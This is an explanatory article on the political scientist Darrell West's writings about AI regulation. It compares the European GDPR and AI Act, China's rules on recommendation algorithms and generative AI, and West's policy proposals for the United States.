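# Darrell West on AI regulation in the United States, the European Union and China

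## Who is Darrell West, and what has he compared?

Darrell M. West is a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit policy research organization in Washington, D.C. He has published books on government and technology since the 2000s and has written on artificial intelligence (AI) policy since the 2010s. Most of his writing on AI is about what the U.S. federal government should do about the technology and how far the American public will trust it. He discusses the European Union and China mainly as comparisons, treating Europe as a place with strict rules and China as a rival. West set out the contrast with Europe in a 2018 report with John R. Allen, a general who was then president of Brookings. The report came out six years before the EU adopted its AI Act and before China issued its main rules on AI.

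### Career

West earned his doctorate at Indiana University in 1981 and then taught political science at Brown University for more than twenty years. From 2000 to 2008 he directed Brown's Taubman Center for Public Policy and ran a public opinion laboratory there. In July 2008 he moved to Washington as vice president and director of Governance Studies, a Brookings research program, where he succeeded Pietro Nivola, according to Brookings' announcement at the time. He still held that post when his report with Allen came out and in August 2020, when the two discussed their book on AI in the Brookings webinar *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence*.

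West no longer runs the program. Brookings' profile, *Darrell M. West*, lists him as a senior fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation, which is part of Governance Studies, and as holder of the Douglas Dillon Chair in Governmental Studies. It also lists many books, including *Air Wars*, on television advertising in election campaigns, and *Digital Government* (2005), which won an American Political Science Association award for the best book on technology. West studied elections and online public services before he turned to AI, and that background shows in his later work on AI, which bases much of its argument on opinion polls.

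West is also co-editor-in-chief of TechTank. He and his colleague Nicol Turner Lee moderate the biweekly podcast of the same name, where they interview researchers and policymakers.

### The writings

Five works are relevant to how the United States, the EU and China govern AI. West wrote two with Allen and two alone, and he hosted the fifth, a podcast episode.

- April 2018: in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (2018), West and Allen survey uses of AI from finance to policing, criticize European data rules and make nine recommendations to the United States.
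- 2020: in *Turning Point*, a book from the Brookings press, West and Allen cover much of the same ground at greater length and add chapters on education, e-commerce and public distrust of technology.
- May 2023: in *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), a commentary for Brookings, West reviews a hearing on generative AI held the day before and suggests that it may be time for a new federal AI agency.
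- May 2025: in *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), also for Brookings, West predicts that public distrust and documented harms will bring demands for regulation.
- September 2026: in the TechTank episode *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, West talks with Tom Wheeler and Bill Galston about current proposals to deal with AI safety concerns.

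West begins the argument of his 2025 commentary with Wheeler's 2023 book *Techlash*, which predicted that rapid innovation and concentrated wealth would lead the public to demand oversight. West and Allen had already written a chapter of *Turning Point* on the same kind of resistance. The chapter drew on several Brookings surveys, including one from 2018 in which 41 percent of Americans were very or somewhat positive about AI, 23 percent were not very positive, and 36 percent did not know or gave no answer.

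### The form of the comparison

None of the three articles on the list compares all three systems of regulation. In 2018 West and Allen contrasted two, "the regulatory approaches of the U.S. and European Union", in a few paragraphs. Most of these come under their recommendation to regulate broad objectives, meaning that the law should set the results wanted from AI rather than inspect how individual algorithms work. They used Europe as their example of the opposite approach and expected the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, to hold back European developers.

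West and Allen had little American material to compare with the GDPR. They had no American AI statute to draw on, and they complain that the country lacked both a coherent data strategy and uniform standards for data protection. They describe a bill in Congress to create an advisory committee, a New York City task force on the algorithms that city agencies use, and the lawsuits that might follow a fatal accident with an Uber test car in Arizona. They are therefore comparing a European law about to take effect with a few early American efforts and their own proposals. This is a reasonable way to argue for a policy, but it could not show how either system performed, since the GDPR came into force only in May 2018, a month after they published.

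The 2018 report treats China mainly as a competitor and a surveillance state. West and Allen assess it by its investment, data and military ambition, and hardly consider its laws. For instance, they report that the United States ranked eighth in the world for the openness of its data and China 93rd, which bears on who can build AI but has little to do with who regulates it well. They discuss the possible drawbacks of strict rules when they write about Europe, but when they turn to China they focus on how strong a rival it is to the United States. Readers therefore cannot tell from these passages whether Chinese rules were stricter or looser than European ones.

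*Turning Point* comes closer to comparing all three. West and Allen include sections on AI policymaking in both China and the EU, according to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, but the reviewer set those sections aside to concentrate on American policy. The book's nine chapters, as the review describes them, are organized by subject, such as health care, transportation and national defense, and none is about a foreign system of regulation. In one of their closing recommendations, West and Allen call for a community of democracies that use AI responsibly, which would presumably include the United States and the EU but not China.

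The joint report and book both appeared before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and before China introduced its rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, so neither work could assess those measures. West's explicit comparisons therefore date from a time when there was little AI law to compare. By 2023 he had much more foreign law to write about, but his commentaries of 2023 and 2025 deal with American politics and do not discuss European or Chinese rules.

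### The three systems and the terms for them

The three governments have since taken different approaches. The EU has one law for the whole field, the AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk uses. It also sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. China has no comprehensive law and issues binding rules for particular services, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The United States relies on existing statutes, presidential orders and state laws.

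The slogan "U.S. innovates, Europe regulates" often sums up the comparison between the United States and Europe. The Commonwealth Club (2025), a public forum in San Francisco, repeated it when announcing a discussion of the subject and cited recent events in support. In July 2025 the EU issued new rules under the AI Act on safety, transparency and copyright, while the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that took a more hands-off approach. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules he considered discriminatory toward American companies, and the European Commission answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make and enforce its own. The club also cautioned that neither Europe nor the United States has anything like a consensus at home.

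Four terms help in comparing the systems more exactly.

Risk-based regulation means rules whose strictness depends on how much harm a use of AI could do. The AI Act is the standard example. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the European Parliament's draft as "primarily an exercise in risk classification". Under that draft, officials would sort uses of AI into high, limited and minimal risk, oversee the high-risk ones, and ban a few outright, including social scoring (rating people by their behavior, status or personal characteristics). Because the rules depend on the use, the same software may be almost free of rules in one setting and closely supervised in another.

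Horizontal regulation is one law that covers many uses of AI, while vertical regulation consists of separate rules for particular kinds of AI or service. The AI Act is mainly horizontal and China's rules are mainly vertical. West and Allen use these terms slightly differently in *Turning Point*. According to the Cato Institute review, their horizontal rules apply across every industry, while their vertical rules address AI problems in specific sectors, such as health care or transportation, rather than specific kinds of algorithm. West and Allen recommend both. Whether a law is horizontal is separate from whether it is risk-based, because a government could write risk-based rules for hospitals alone, or a single law for all industries that treats every use alike.

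In this comparison, federal preemption is a concern specific to the United States. It means a national law or rule that stops the states from making or enforcing their own. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure requirements to mandatory safety testing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. When West wrote his commentary in May of that year, Congress was considering a bill to preempt state regulation of AI and halt its enforcement for ten years. Preemption can clear the way for one national standard, but it can also leave no rules in place if Congress removes the state rules and passes none of its own. People who favor uniform rules may therefore disagree sharply about a particular preemption bill.

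The last term, regulating broad objectives, is West and Allen's own. It is easy to confuse with risk-based regulation, but it concerns whether officials look at an AI system's results or its inner workings, while risk-based regulation concerns how strict they are. A government could adopt both, so West and Allen's criticism of the GDPR is not evidence that either of them would object to sorting uses of AI by risk.

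### West's work and his colleagues' work

Readers can easily mistake the views of other people at Brookings for West's. While he was vice president, he led Brookings' *AI Governance* series, in which scholars from inside and outside the institution identified problems with AI and proposed remedies. The contributors wrote their own papers, and Brookings states in its publications that each one represents "the sole views of its author(s)". Brookings has no institutional position on European or Chinese law that could be attributed to West because he was vice president.

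Two of West's pieces are easy to confuse with work by others. Brookings published his commentary on the Senate hearing of May 16, 2023, and a separate piece that he did not write, *The US government should regulate AI* (2023). The full title of that piece ties domestic regulation to American leadership in international AI governance, an argument closer to a comparison of national systems than anything in West's commentary. His 2025 piece has nearly the same title as a Council on Foreign Relations article on a coming AI backlash, which puts more weight on military and economic competition.

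The podcast needs the same care as evidence of West's views, since he is only one of its two moderators. In *What experts and the public think about AI*, Turner Lee and Anderson (2025) discussed a survey on much the same theme as West's prediction of a backlash, eight days before he published it. Monica Anderson, who directs internet and technology research at the Pew Research Center, reported that nearly six in ten AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17 percent of the public. The finding is consistent with West's argument, but Turner Lee hosted the episode and West took no part. Another episode, Brookings' *Navigating the future of AI governance*, dealt with proposed AI legislation in the EU and the United States. The topic of a TechTank episode does not by itself establish what either moderator thinks of the laws discussed, and a guest's opinion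 is even weaker evidence.

West wrote both the 2018 report and *Turning Point* with Allen, and their sections are not credited individually, so the accurate attribution for the report's claims about Europe and China is "West and Allen". West discussed the book on his own in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, where he was asked why AI is more than a technical matter and calls for changes in infrastructure, work and culture.

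Even in the pieces West wrote alone, some of the positions are other people's. His 2023 commentary describes risk-based rules, with tighter oversight for uses that involve human safety or biomedical risk, but he was reporting the case that Christina Montgomery, a vice president of IBM, had made to the senators. The passage therefore doesn't show West's own view of the European model. West himself suggests a new agency at the end of the article.

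## What does West say about European regulation?

West's main claim about Europe is that strict data protection law will hold back its AI industry, and his main example is the self-driving car. The criticism of European data rules in his 2018 report with Allen is clearly his own, because it appears in nearly the same words in *Moving forward* (2016), a paper he wrote alone that compares policy on self-driving vehicles in China, Europe, Japan, Korea and the United States.

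### The argument from self-driving cars

Many self-driving cars rely on high-definition maps, which record lane markings, curbs and signs to within a few centimeters. Companies make these maps by sending camera cars through the streets, and West and Allen point out that European rules limit what those cars may collect. They also say that the GDPR severely restricts AI because it prohibits automated decisions that significantly affect people and lets citizens review how a digital service made its choices. Self-driving cars have to track location and movement, so West and Allen expect these rules to make it hard for European designers to put AI and detailed maps into cars. They predict that, as a result, "fully autonomous driving will stagnate in Europe" and European companies will fall behind the rest of the world.

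West and Allen say the rules will have these effects "if interpreted stringently", but three sentences later they drop the condition and write that the EU "is putting" its manufacturers and software designers at a significant disadvantage. The GDPR had not yet come into force, and they cite three press articles for the whole passage. Amazon, which had a commercial interest in data rules, helped pay for the report, although Brookings states that the conclusions are the authors' own.

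### Street maps

The complaint about mapping comes largely from Google's experience with Street View, its service of street-level photographs. West named Google in 2016, while the 2018 version refers to technology firms in general. He says that the EU fined the company, but national regulators, including those in France and Germany, imposed the Street View fines because Google's cars had also collected personal information from unencrypted Wi-Fi networks. Mapping roads doesn't require the contents of Wi-Fi traffic, so the fines are weak evidence that Europe made mapping harder.

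West's examples from Germany are better. Google had to notify the public before it photographed streets there and could keep images of private homes only for a limited time. It also had to let people opt out, which 3 percent did. Such rules add costs and may leave maps out of date for longer. But a car needs the locations of the lane and the curb, and a company can record both while blurring the house behind them.

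West also wrote in 2016 that self-driving vehicles could not navigate safely without these maps. That is no longer true of every design. Tesla built its Full Self-Driving system to work mainly from cameras, without high-definition maps, although the version it sells to drivers still requires them to watch the road.

### What the GDPR prohibits

West and Allen quote a summary that says the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) prohibits "any automated decision" that significantly affects EU citizens. Article 22 of the regulation is narrower. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains that processing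 is automated when no human intervenes. The rule applies if a bank's software rejects a loan application that no employee looks at, but generally not if an employee seriously weighs the application before deciding.

Even a fully automated decision is lawful in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organization.
- EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's interests.
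- The person has given explicit consent.

In the contract and consent cases, the organization must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

West and Allen's word "prohibit" is easier to defend than "any". *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) describes a dispute among legal scholars over whether the article bans such decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted it as a ban in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It also held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. On this point, at least, the court adopted the strict interpretation that West and Allen worried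 about.

The weakest part of West and Allen's argument is the connection to cars. The summary they quote lists techniques that evaluate a person's "location, or movements", and they say that a car must track location and movements too. But in the GDPR those words come from the definition of profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about a person. A car that works out its own position on the road is not profiling anyone, and its decision to brake is very different from the decisions about credit or employment that Article 22 mainly concerns. Other parts of the GDPR apply when a car's cameras record faces and license plates, and West and Allen could have made a stronger case from those.

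Their account of the right to review algorithmic choices is closer to the GDPR's text. *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR* (2022), a chapter in a handbook on EU data protection, describes a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used a person's data to reach a result, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The law therefore requires companies to explain the decision to the person affected, which is a smaller demand than publishing their algorithms.

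### Self-driving services in Europe in 2026

West and Allen were right that Europe would fall behind. In June 2026, AFP reported that trials of driverless taxis would start across Europe over the coming months, "seven years behind schedule" (*Europe opening up to self-driving taxis*, Digital Journal, 2026). The Tuoi Tre News version, published under the same title that year, described the services as already booming in the United States and China.

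Europe has since moved faster. France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a declaration that month to coordinate tests across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026). Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) reported that by September a wave of approvals across the EU had covered Tesla's system and driverless trucks that run between Lidl supermarket warehouses. It also reported that regulators were accepting the technology faster than expected. The technology is spreading even though the GDPR, which was expected to make it stagnate, has applied since 2018.

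Several other things may explain the delay. The Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, in *Fahrerlose Robotaxis*, cites narrow streets, strict rules and unsettled questions of liability. EU vehicle law was one obstacle, because the 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles covered only small series, which meant at most 1,500 passenger cars of each type a year. Regulation therefore probably slowed European companies, but much of it concerned vehicle safety and liability rather than data protection, which West and Allen blamed.

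Public reluctance is a less convincing explanation for why robotaxis spread in the United States before Europe, because Germans and Americans were about equally cautious. West, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Smart Transportation in China and the United States*, cite a survey in which 33 percent of Germans and 31 percent of Americans supported a rapid expansion of self-driving vehicles, compared with 74 percent of Chinese.

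China's experience also weakens the argument about maps. In 2016 China did not allow public maps more accurate than 50 meters, and West thought this put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. They still built one of the two leading robotaxi industries. The severe restriction did not stop self-driving cars there, either because the government relaxed its rules or because companies may have found ways to work within them.

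### Broad objectives and black boxes

West and Allen use Europe to argue that governments should regulate broad objectives rather than try to "crack open the 'black boxes'" of specific algorithms. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden. They believe that regulating individual algorithms will limit innovation and make it difficult for companies to use AI.

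They do not list the objectives, but elsewhere they mention mortgage lending as an area where AI could discriminate. Under their proposal, for example, a law could forbid lenders to treat equally qualified applicants differently because of race and leave the choice of software to the bank. Officials could then compare approval rates, but if the rates differed, officials would need to know why. The software might be using race, a neighborhood that stands in for race, or a real difference in income. It is hard to tell these apart without examining how the system makes its decisions.

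West and Allen seem to recognize this elsewhere in the report. When they discuss ethics, they say some people want to understand how algorithms work and what choices they involve, and they present the GDPR as the EU's answer. They explain that it lets people contest important decisions, appeal for human intervention and learn how the "black box" operates. Later they criticize the same law for giving citizens a right to review algorithmic choices. Yet in their next recommendation, on bias, they write that "more transparency is needed in how AI systems operate".

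These positions are compatible if companies explain their decisions to the people affected while officials stay out of the design of algorithms. This is roughly what the GDPR requires, so West and Allen's proposal may be closer to the European law than their criticism suggests.

### The AI Act

The AI Act works differently from the GDPR. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the EU modeled it on its product safety law and assigned AI systems to tiers of risk. There are four tiers:

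- The Act bans a few uses outright, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.
- High-risk uses include software that ranks job applicants. Its provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.
- Some systems carry only a duty of openness. For example, a chatbot must let people know that they are talking to a machine.
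- Most other software, such as spam filters, has minimal risk and gets almost no new duties.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies do much of the checking themselves. *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a West colleague's analysis of the draft for Brookings, describes a combination of self-certification and government oversight for many high-risk systems.

General-purpose models have separate rules, which took effect in August 2025. Their providers must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

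Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to start on the same day, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027. They also delayed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU is therefore enforcing its rules for the largest models before most of its rules for high-risk uses.

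### Does the 2018 objection apply to the AI Act?

West does not assess the Act in any of his main writings on AI policy. He and Allen discussed *Turning Point* at an event on April 21, 2021, the day the Commission proposed the law, and Brookings (2021) published a transcript. That draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so even a comment on it would not be a view of the final law. Brookings does not attribute an opinion of the Act to West in its summary of the March 2024 podcast episode on AI legislation, which he hosted. It is therefore an inference that the 2018 objection applies to the Act.

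The objection applies only weakly to the Act's general design. Most AI systems face few or no new duties, and the strict rules depend on what a system is for. Many of the high-risk duties also resemble broad objectives, because they describe a result, such as adequate accuracy or effective human oversight, and let the company decide how to achieve it. Self-driving cars, the main example in 2018, fall largely outside these duties because the Act leaves them to EU vehicle law.

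The objection is stronger where officials can look inside a system. National authorities may ask for the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to check compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient. The Commission may also seek access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. These powers come closest to opening a black box. The rules for general-purpose models also apply whatever the model is used for, so a company cannot avoid them by choosing harmless uses. Someone who accepted West and Allen's argument could support the risk tiers and still object to these powers.

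### Do EU rules explain Europe's lag in AI?

West and Allen's larger claim, that regulation makes Europe less competitive, still has supporters. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Chivot and Castro (2019) argued in *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive* that AI depends on data and that poor rules on data processing reduce its benefits. More recently, FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* called on the EU to rethink the AI Act as AI flourishes in the United States and the Gulf. However, faster growth elsewhere does not show that regulation caused the difference.

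Better evidence comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million mobile apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half after it took effect. This is strong evidence that data rules can reduce the supply of new products. But an app is much cheaper to make than a leading AI model, and the study does not show how much of Europe's lag in AI comes from the GDPR.

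In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford disputes that regulation is the main cause of the gap. She attributes more of it to Europe's fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. In *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), a paper for Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni recommends more investment and digital infrastructure, and warns that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting standards.

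The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it cannot have caused a European lag that began earlier, though companies may have held back investment in anticipation. West was already writing in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, that European countries had few strong technology companies of their own and often depended on foreign firms for mapping, chips and Internet services. Older rules, such as the 1995 data protection directive that the GDPR replaced, could have contributed to the lag, but West did not show that they had.

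The 2018 report leaves out this shortage of European technology companies, which makes data protection look more important than it did in West's earlier paper. In 2016 he also complained that differences in rules between European countries created problems for designers. A single AI law for the whole EU could ease that problem, even if it adds new duties.

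## What does West say about China?

Since the 2018 report with Allen, West has written several more times about China's surveillance and its investment in AI, but he has not assessed China's AI rules in any of his main writings.

### China as a rival

West and Allen attribute China's "rapid strides" to its national goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, set that goal in a plan published in 2017, nine months before they wrote their report. American fears of losing an "AI race" to China began the same year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

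West and Allen's main figure for the plan is $150 billion, but they use it inconsistently. In a passage on economic growth, they say China intends to invest that amount. In a passage on defense, they quote a New York Times article, according to which China plans to "build a domestic industry worth almost $150 billion". The second description is correct, because the State Council's target for 2030 was a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $148 billion at the time. That is roughly what the industry's companies would sell, not what governments and companies would invest. Readers who mistake the $150 billion for a Chinese budget and compare it with the $1.1 billion that West and Allen give for unclassified federal spending on AI will greatly overestimate the gap.

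The investment version no longer appears in *Turning Point*. The book's first chapter, *What Is AI?* (West and Allen, 2020), gives only the size of the industry.

Their other evidence of Chinese strength is mixed. They report that cities such as Shenzhen offered up to $1 million to support AI laboratories, enough to pay for only a handful of researchers. They cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast that AI would add $7 trillion to China's economy by 2030, almost half of the global gain, but also a McKinsey finding that China was behind the United States and Britain in putting AI to use. They also report that China had 8.9 percent of the world's AI researchers, compared with 13.9 percent for the United States.

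West and Allen were right to take China seriously as a competitor. iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites research by MIT and the AI platform Hugging Face on open models, which anyone can download. Over a year, Chinese models accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads worldwide and American models for 15.8 percent. The figures measure popularity rather than ability, but they show that developers outside China use Chinese models.

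### Data and privacy

West and Allen see data as a strength of both China and the United States. They quote a report that Chinese companies have "voices, faces and other biometric data in vast quantities", which help them improve their products. Biometric data are physical measurements that can identify a person. In 2020 West and Allen added that China's large population and "limited privacy restrictions" let it train AI on a massive scale. They see openness as the American advantage, reflected in the ranking that put the United States eighth and China 93rd.

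China can have more data and still rank lower, because such rankings mostly measure whether governments publish records like budgets, maps and election results, and don't count private data such as a company's collection of faces. In 2018 West and Allen called the American position a substantial advantage over China, and the ranking supports this. In the book they changed this to an advantage "over other nations", although the United States ranked eighth, behind at least seven other countries. The ranking was also a poor guide to who would build strong AI, because language models learn mostly from text on the internet and in books.

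The remark about limited privacy restrictions is now out of date for companies. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them and refuse a decision that a company makes solely by automated means. West and Allen had criticized similar rights in the GDPR two years before the Chinese law was in draft. The law gives the police much more freedom than it gives companies.

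### The surveillance state

West and Allen call China "the world's leading AI-powered surveillance state". Their example is a program named Sharp Eyes, under which, they write, the police combine five kinds of information in a "police cloud":

- video images
- social media activity
- online purchases
- travel records
- personal identity

Together, these records reveal more than any one of them does. For example, a station camera captures only a face, but software can match the face to an identity record, and the police can then look up that person's train tickets, purchases and posts.

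West and Allen describe two efforts as one program. Sharp Eyes mainly connected public and private security cameras, while the police clouds were databases that local police forces built under a separate project. In 2018 the police had combined only part of this information, so West and Allen make the system sound more complete than it was. They also do not compare it with surveillance in other countries, although few specialists would dispute that China's was the most extensive.

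West's account of whom China monitors has changed. In 2018 he and Allen said the database helped the authorities track "criminals, potential law-breakers, and terrorists", and did not mention political repression. In an April 2025 commentary for Brookings, West called China perhaps the "starkest example" of AI surveillance and said the authorities there use it to find dissidents and government critics. He does not mention Xinjiang in either piece, though Chinese police have used such systems most intensively there, against Uyghurs and other Muslims.

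Most of that commentary, Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025), is about the United States. West notes that the Department of Homeland Security had confirmed using digital tools to examine the social media posts of visa and green card applicants. He also cites a report that officials were using AI to search the Environmental Protection Agency's communications for hostility to Trump or Elon Musk, which the agency denied. He concludes that the law should bar federal agencies from using AI or facial recognition to spy on individuals or monitor their public statements. This is the clearest lesson West draws from China for American law.

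Biometric Update's *Digital authoritarianism increasing as AI-enhanced surveillance reshapes federal policies under Trump* cites West's analysis to support a similar argument about American agencies.

### Allen's warning and West's own remarks

Allen made the strongest statement about China from the period of *Turning Point*. In July 2020 he and West discussed the book on the Lawfare Podcast, and Brookings published the transcript as *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020). The host, Benjamin Wittes, asked Allen whether AI was mainly about rivalry between great powers. Allen answered that he had always sought cooperation with China but that the United States could not let the Chinese "dictate the technology of artificial intelligence", partly because of China's surveillance of its population. West did not discuss China in the episode.

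When West spoke alone to the Los Angeles Review of Books, he focused more on economic planning. He said that China, like Singapore and South Korea, was "systematic" in choosing where to invest in AI, while the American process was "haphazard" and depended on companies pursuing individual products. He also said that the Chinese government was "completely comfortable" with a few dominant companies in key sectors, because it could keep track of two or three more easily than 300, and because those companies could pool huge amounts of data.

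Events soon cast doubt on that second remark. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and in April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its dominance in online shopping. The government could evidently keep track of these companies but was not comfortable with their power.

West and Allen also see China as a country to negotiate with. In 2018 they warned that China and Russia were less troubled than the United States by the ethics of autonomous weapons. After the book came out, they proposed agreements on military AI in Brookings' *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*. Under these agreements, people would make the final decisions on missile launches and drone attacks, countries would keep AI out of nuclear command systems, and inspectors would check compliance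 on site. They argue that China and Russia must take part, because otherwise democracies would restrain themselves while their adversaries did not.

The two governments have taken small steps in this direction. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in September 2026, according to iFeng, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither agreement includes the inspections that West and Allen wanted.

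### China's AI rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued three main sets of AI rules together with other agencies:

- **Recommendation algorithms (March 2022).** Companies must tell users when an algorithm chooses what they see and let them turn off personalized recommendations. They may not use algorithms to charge some customers unreasonably different prices, and delivery platforms must protect workers' rights when they assign orders. Services able to influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the regulator.
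- **Synthetic media (January 2023).** Companies must label realistic AI-generated or altered content that could mislead the public. They must verify users' identities and tell users to get consent before editing another person's face or voice.
- **Generative AI (August 2023).** Companies that offer such services to the public in China must obtain training data lawfully, respect intellectual property and work to prevent discrimination. They must also uphold "core socialist values". Services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment. The rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

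Further rules that took effect in September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's data that software can read.

A 2024 technical document shows how the security assessment works. The company tests its model on at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, including politically forbidden ones, but no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer. The test measures the model's answers and not how it produces them, so it is a form of regulating broad objectives. West and Allen had very different objectives in mind, but their method also lets a government choose censorship as its objective.

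Chinese companies were able to compete in AI despite censorship, which some experts had expected to prevent them from doing so. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites a prediction by Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, that censorship made Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT". In January 2025 the little-known company DeepSeek released R1, a model similar to ChatGPT that quickly attracted worldwide attention. This also poses a problem for West and Allen's argument about Europe, since Chinese developers advanced under rules that are in some respects stricter than European ones.

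These rules are consistent with what West says about surveillance, because they mainly restrict companies and leave the police free to keep collecting and combining data.

### The plan for an AI law

The Chinese government says it is working on a general AI law. In July 2024 the Communist Party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered potentially significant. According to iFeng, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said on November 3, 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Developers and operators would have to manage risks and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden, the government would allow transition periods and create regulatory sandboxes,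 in which companies can test products under looser rules and official supervision.

At the same briefing, Wang said no single company or country could solve the problem of AI safety and proposed that countries develop safety standards together, as Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026) reports.

So far this is only a promise, and it isn't a new one. The planning agency had said in July that it would speed up the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, and the State Council had put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023.

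### Is China's approach "state-led"?

Many people describe Chinese AI as state-led, and West's word "systematic" also suggests this. The summary of *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a Brookings podcast hosted by West's colleague Hass (2026), attributes Chinese innovation to state planning and American innovation to private investment, but also warns that talk of a race oversimplifies both countries' goals.

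The label fits the government's power to set goals and forbid content, but it fits less well for building AI and writing detailed rules. A private hedge fund financed DeepSeek, and companies run the tests for their own security assessments. A draft of the generative AI measures would have required training data to be true and accurate, but after companies and scholars objected, regulators asked only for effective steps to improve accuracy. Companies also help write technical standards. China's market regulator worked with leading firms and research institutes on 29 basic international standards for AI, according to People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). "State-directed" would be more accurate, since the government sets the limits and private companies do much of the work within them.

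### What the United States could borrow

West has not proposed copying any of China's rules, but several would work without censorship. Congress could require labels on realistic synthetic video, let people turn off personalized recommendations, or make developers report serious incidents. Companies might challenge a labeling requirement in court as compelled speech.

The register of algorithms would need more changes. China requires a service to file if it can influence public opinion, so the requirement serves political control. An American version could instead cover systems that make decisions about loans, jobs or medical care, and ask companies for evidence of errors and discrimination. It would also have to limit what officials could do with the information, because they could use it to pressure the companies that run powerful systems. West's 2025 commentary on surveillance gives reasons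 to take that risk seriously in the United States too.

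## What does West think the United States should do?

West wants national rules that protect privacy, prevent discrimination and keep AI safe without holding back innovation. He has asked more of the government over time. In 2018 he and Allen wanted an advisory committee, and by 2023 he was suggesting a new federal agency to regulate AI.

### The nine recommendations of 2018

In their 2018 report for Brookings, West and Allen argue that the United States was spending too little on AI and making poor use of its data. Researchers had few ways to study data that companies held, and it was often unclear who owned the data. West and Allen put federal spending on unclassified AI technology at $1.1 billion in 2015, which they call far less than China was spending, though they give no Chinese figure for comparison. The $1.1 billion figure comes from Senate testimony that Greg Brockman, a co-founder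 of OpenAI, gave in November 2016.

They recommend that the United States:

- give researchers better access to government and business data
- increase federal investment in AI
- expand digital education and job training
- create a federal advisory committee on AI
- work with state and local officials
- regulate broad objectives more than specific algorithms
- extend discrimination law to digital platforms
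- keep AI systems under human oversight and control
- penalize malicious uses of AI and improve cybersecurity

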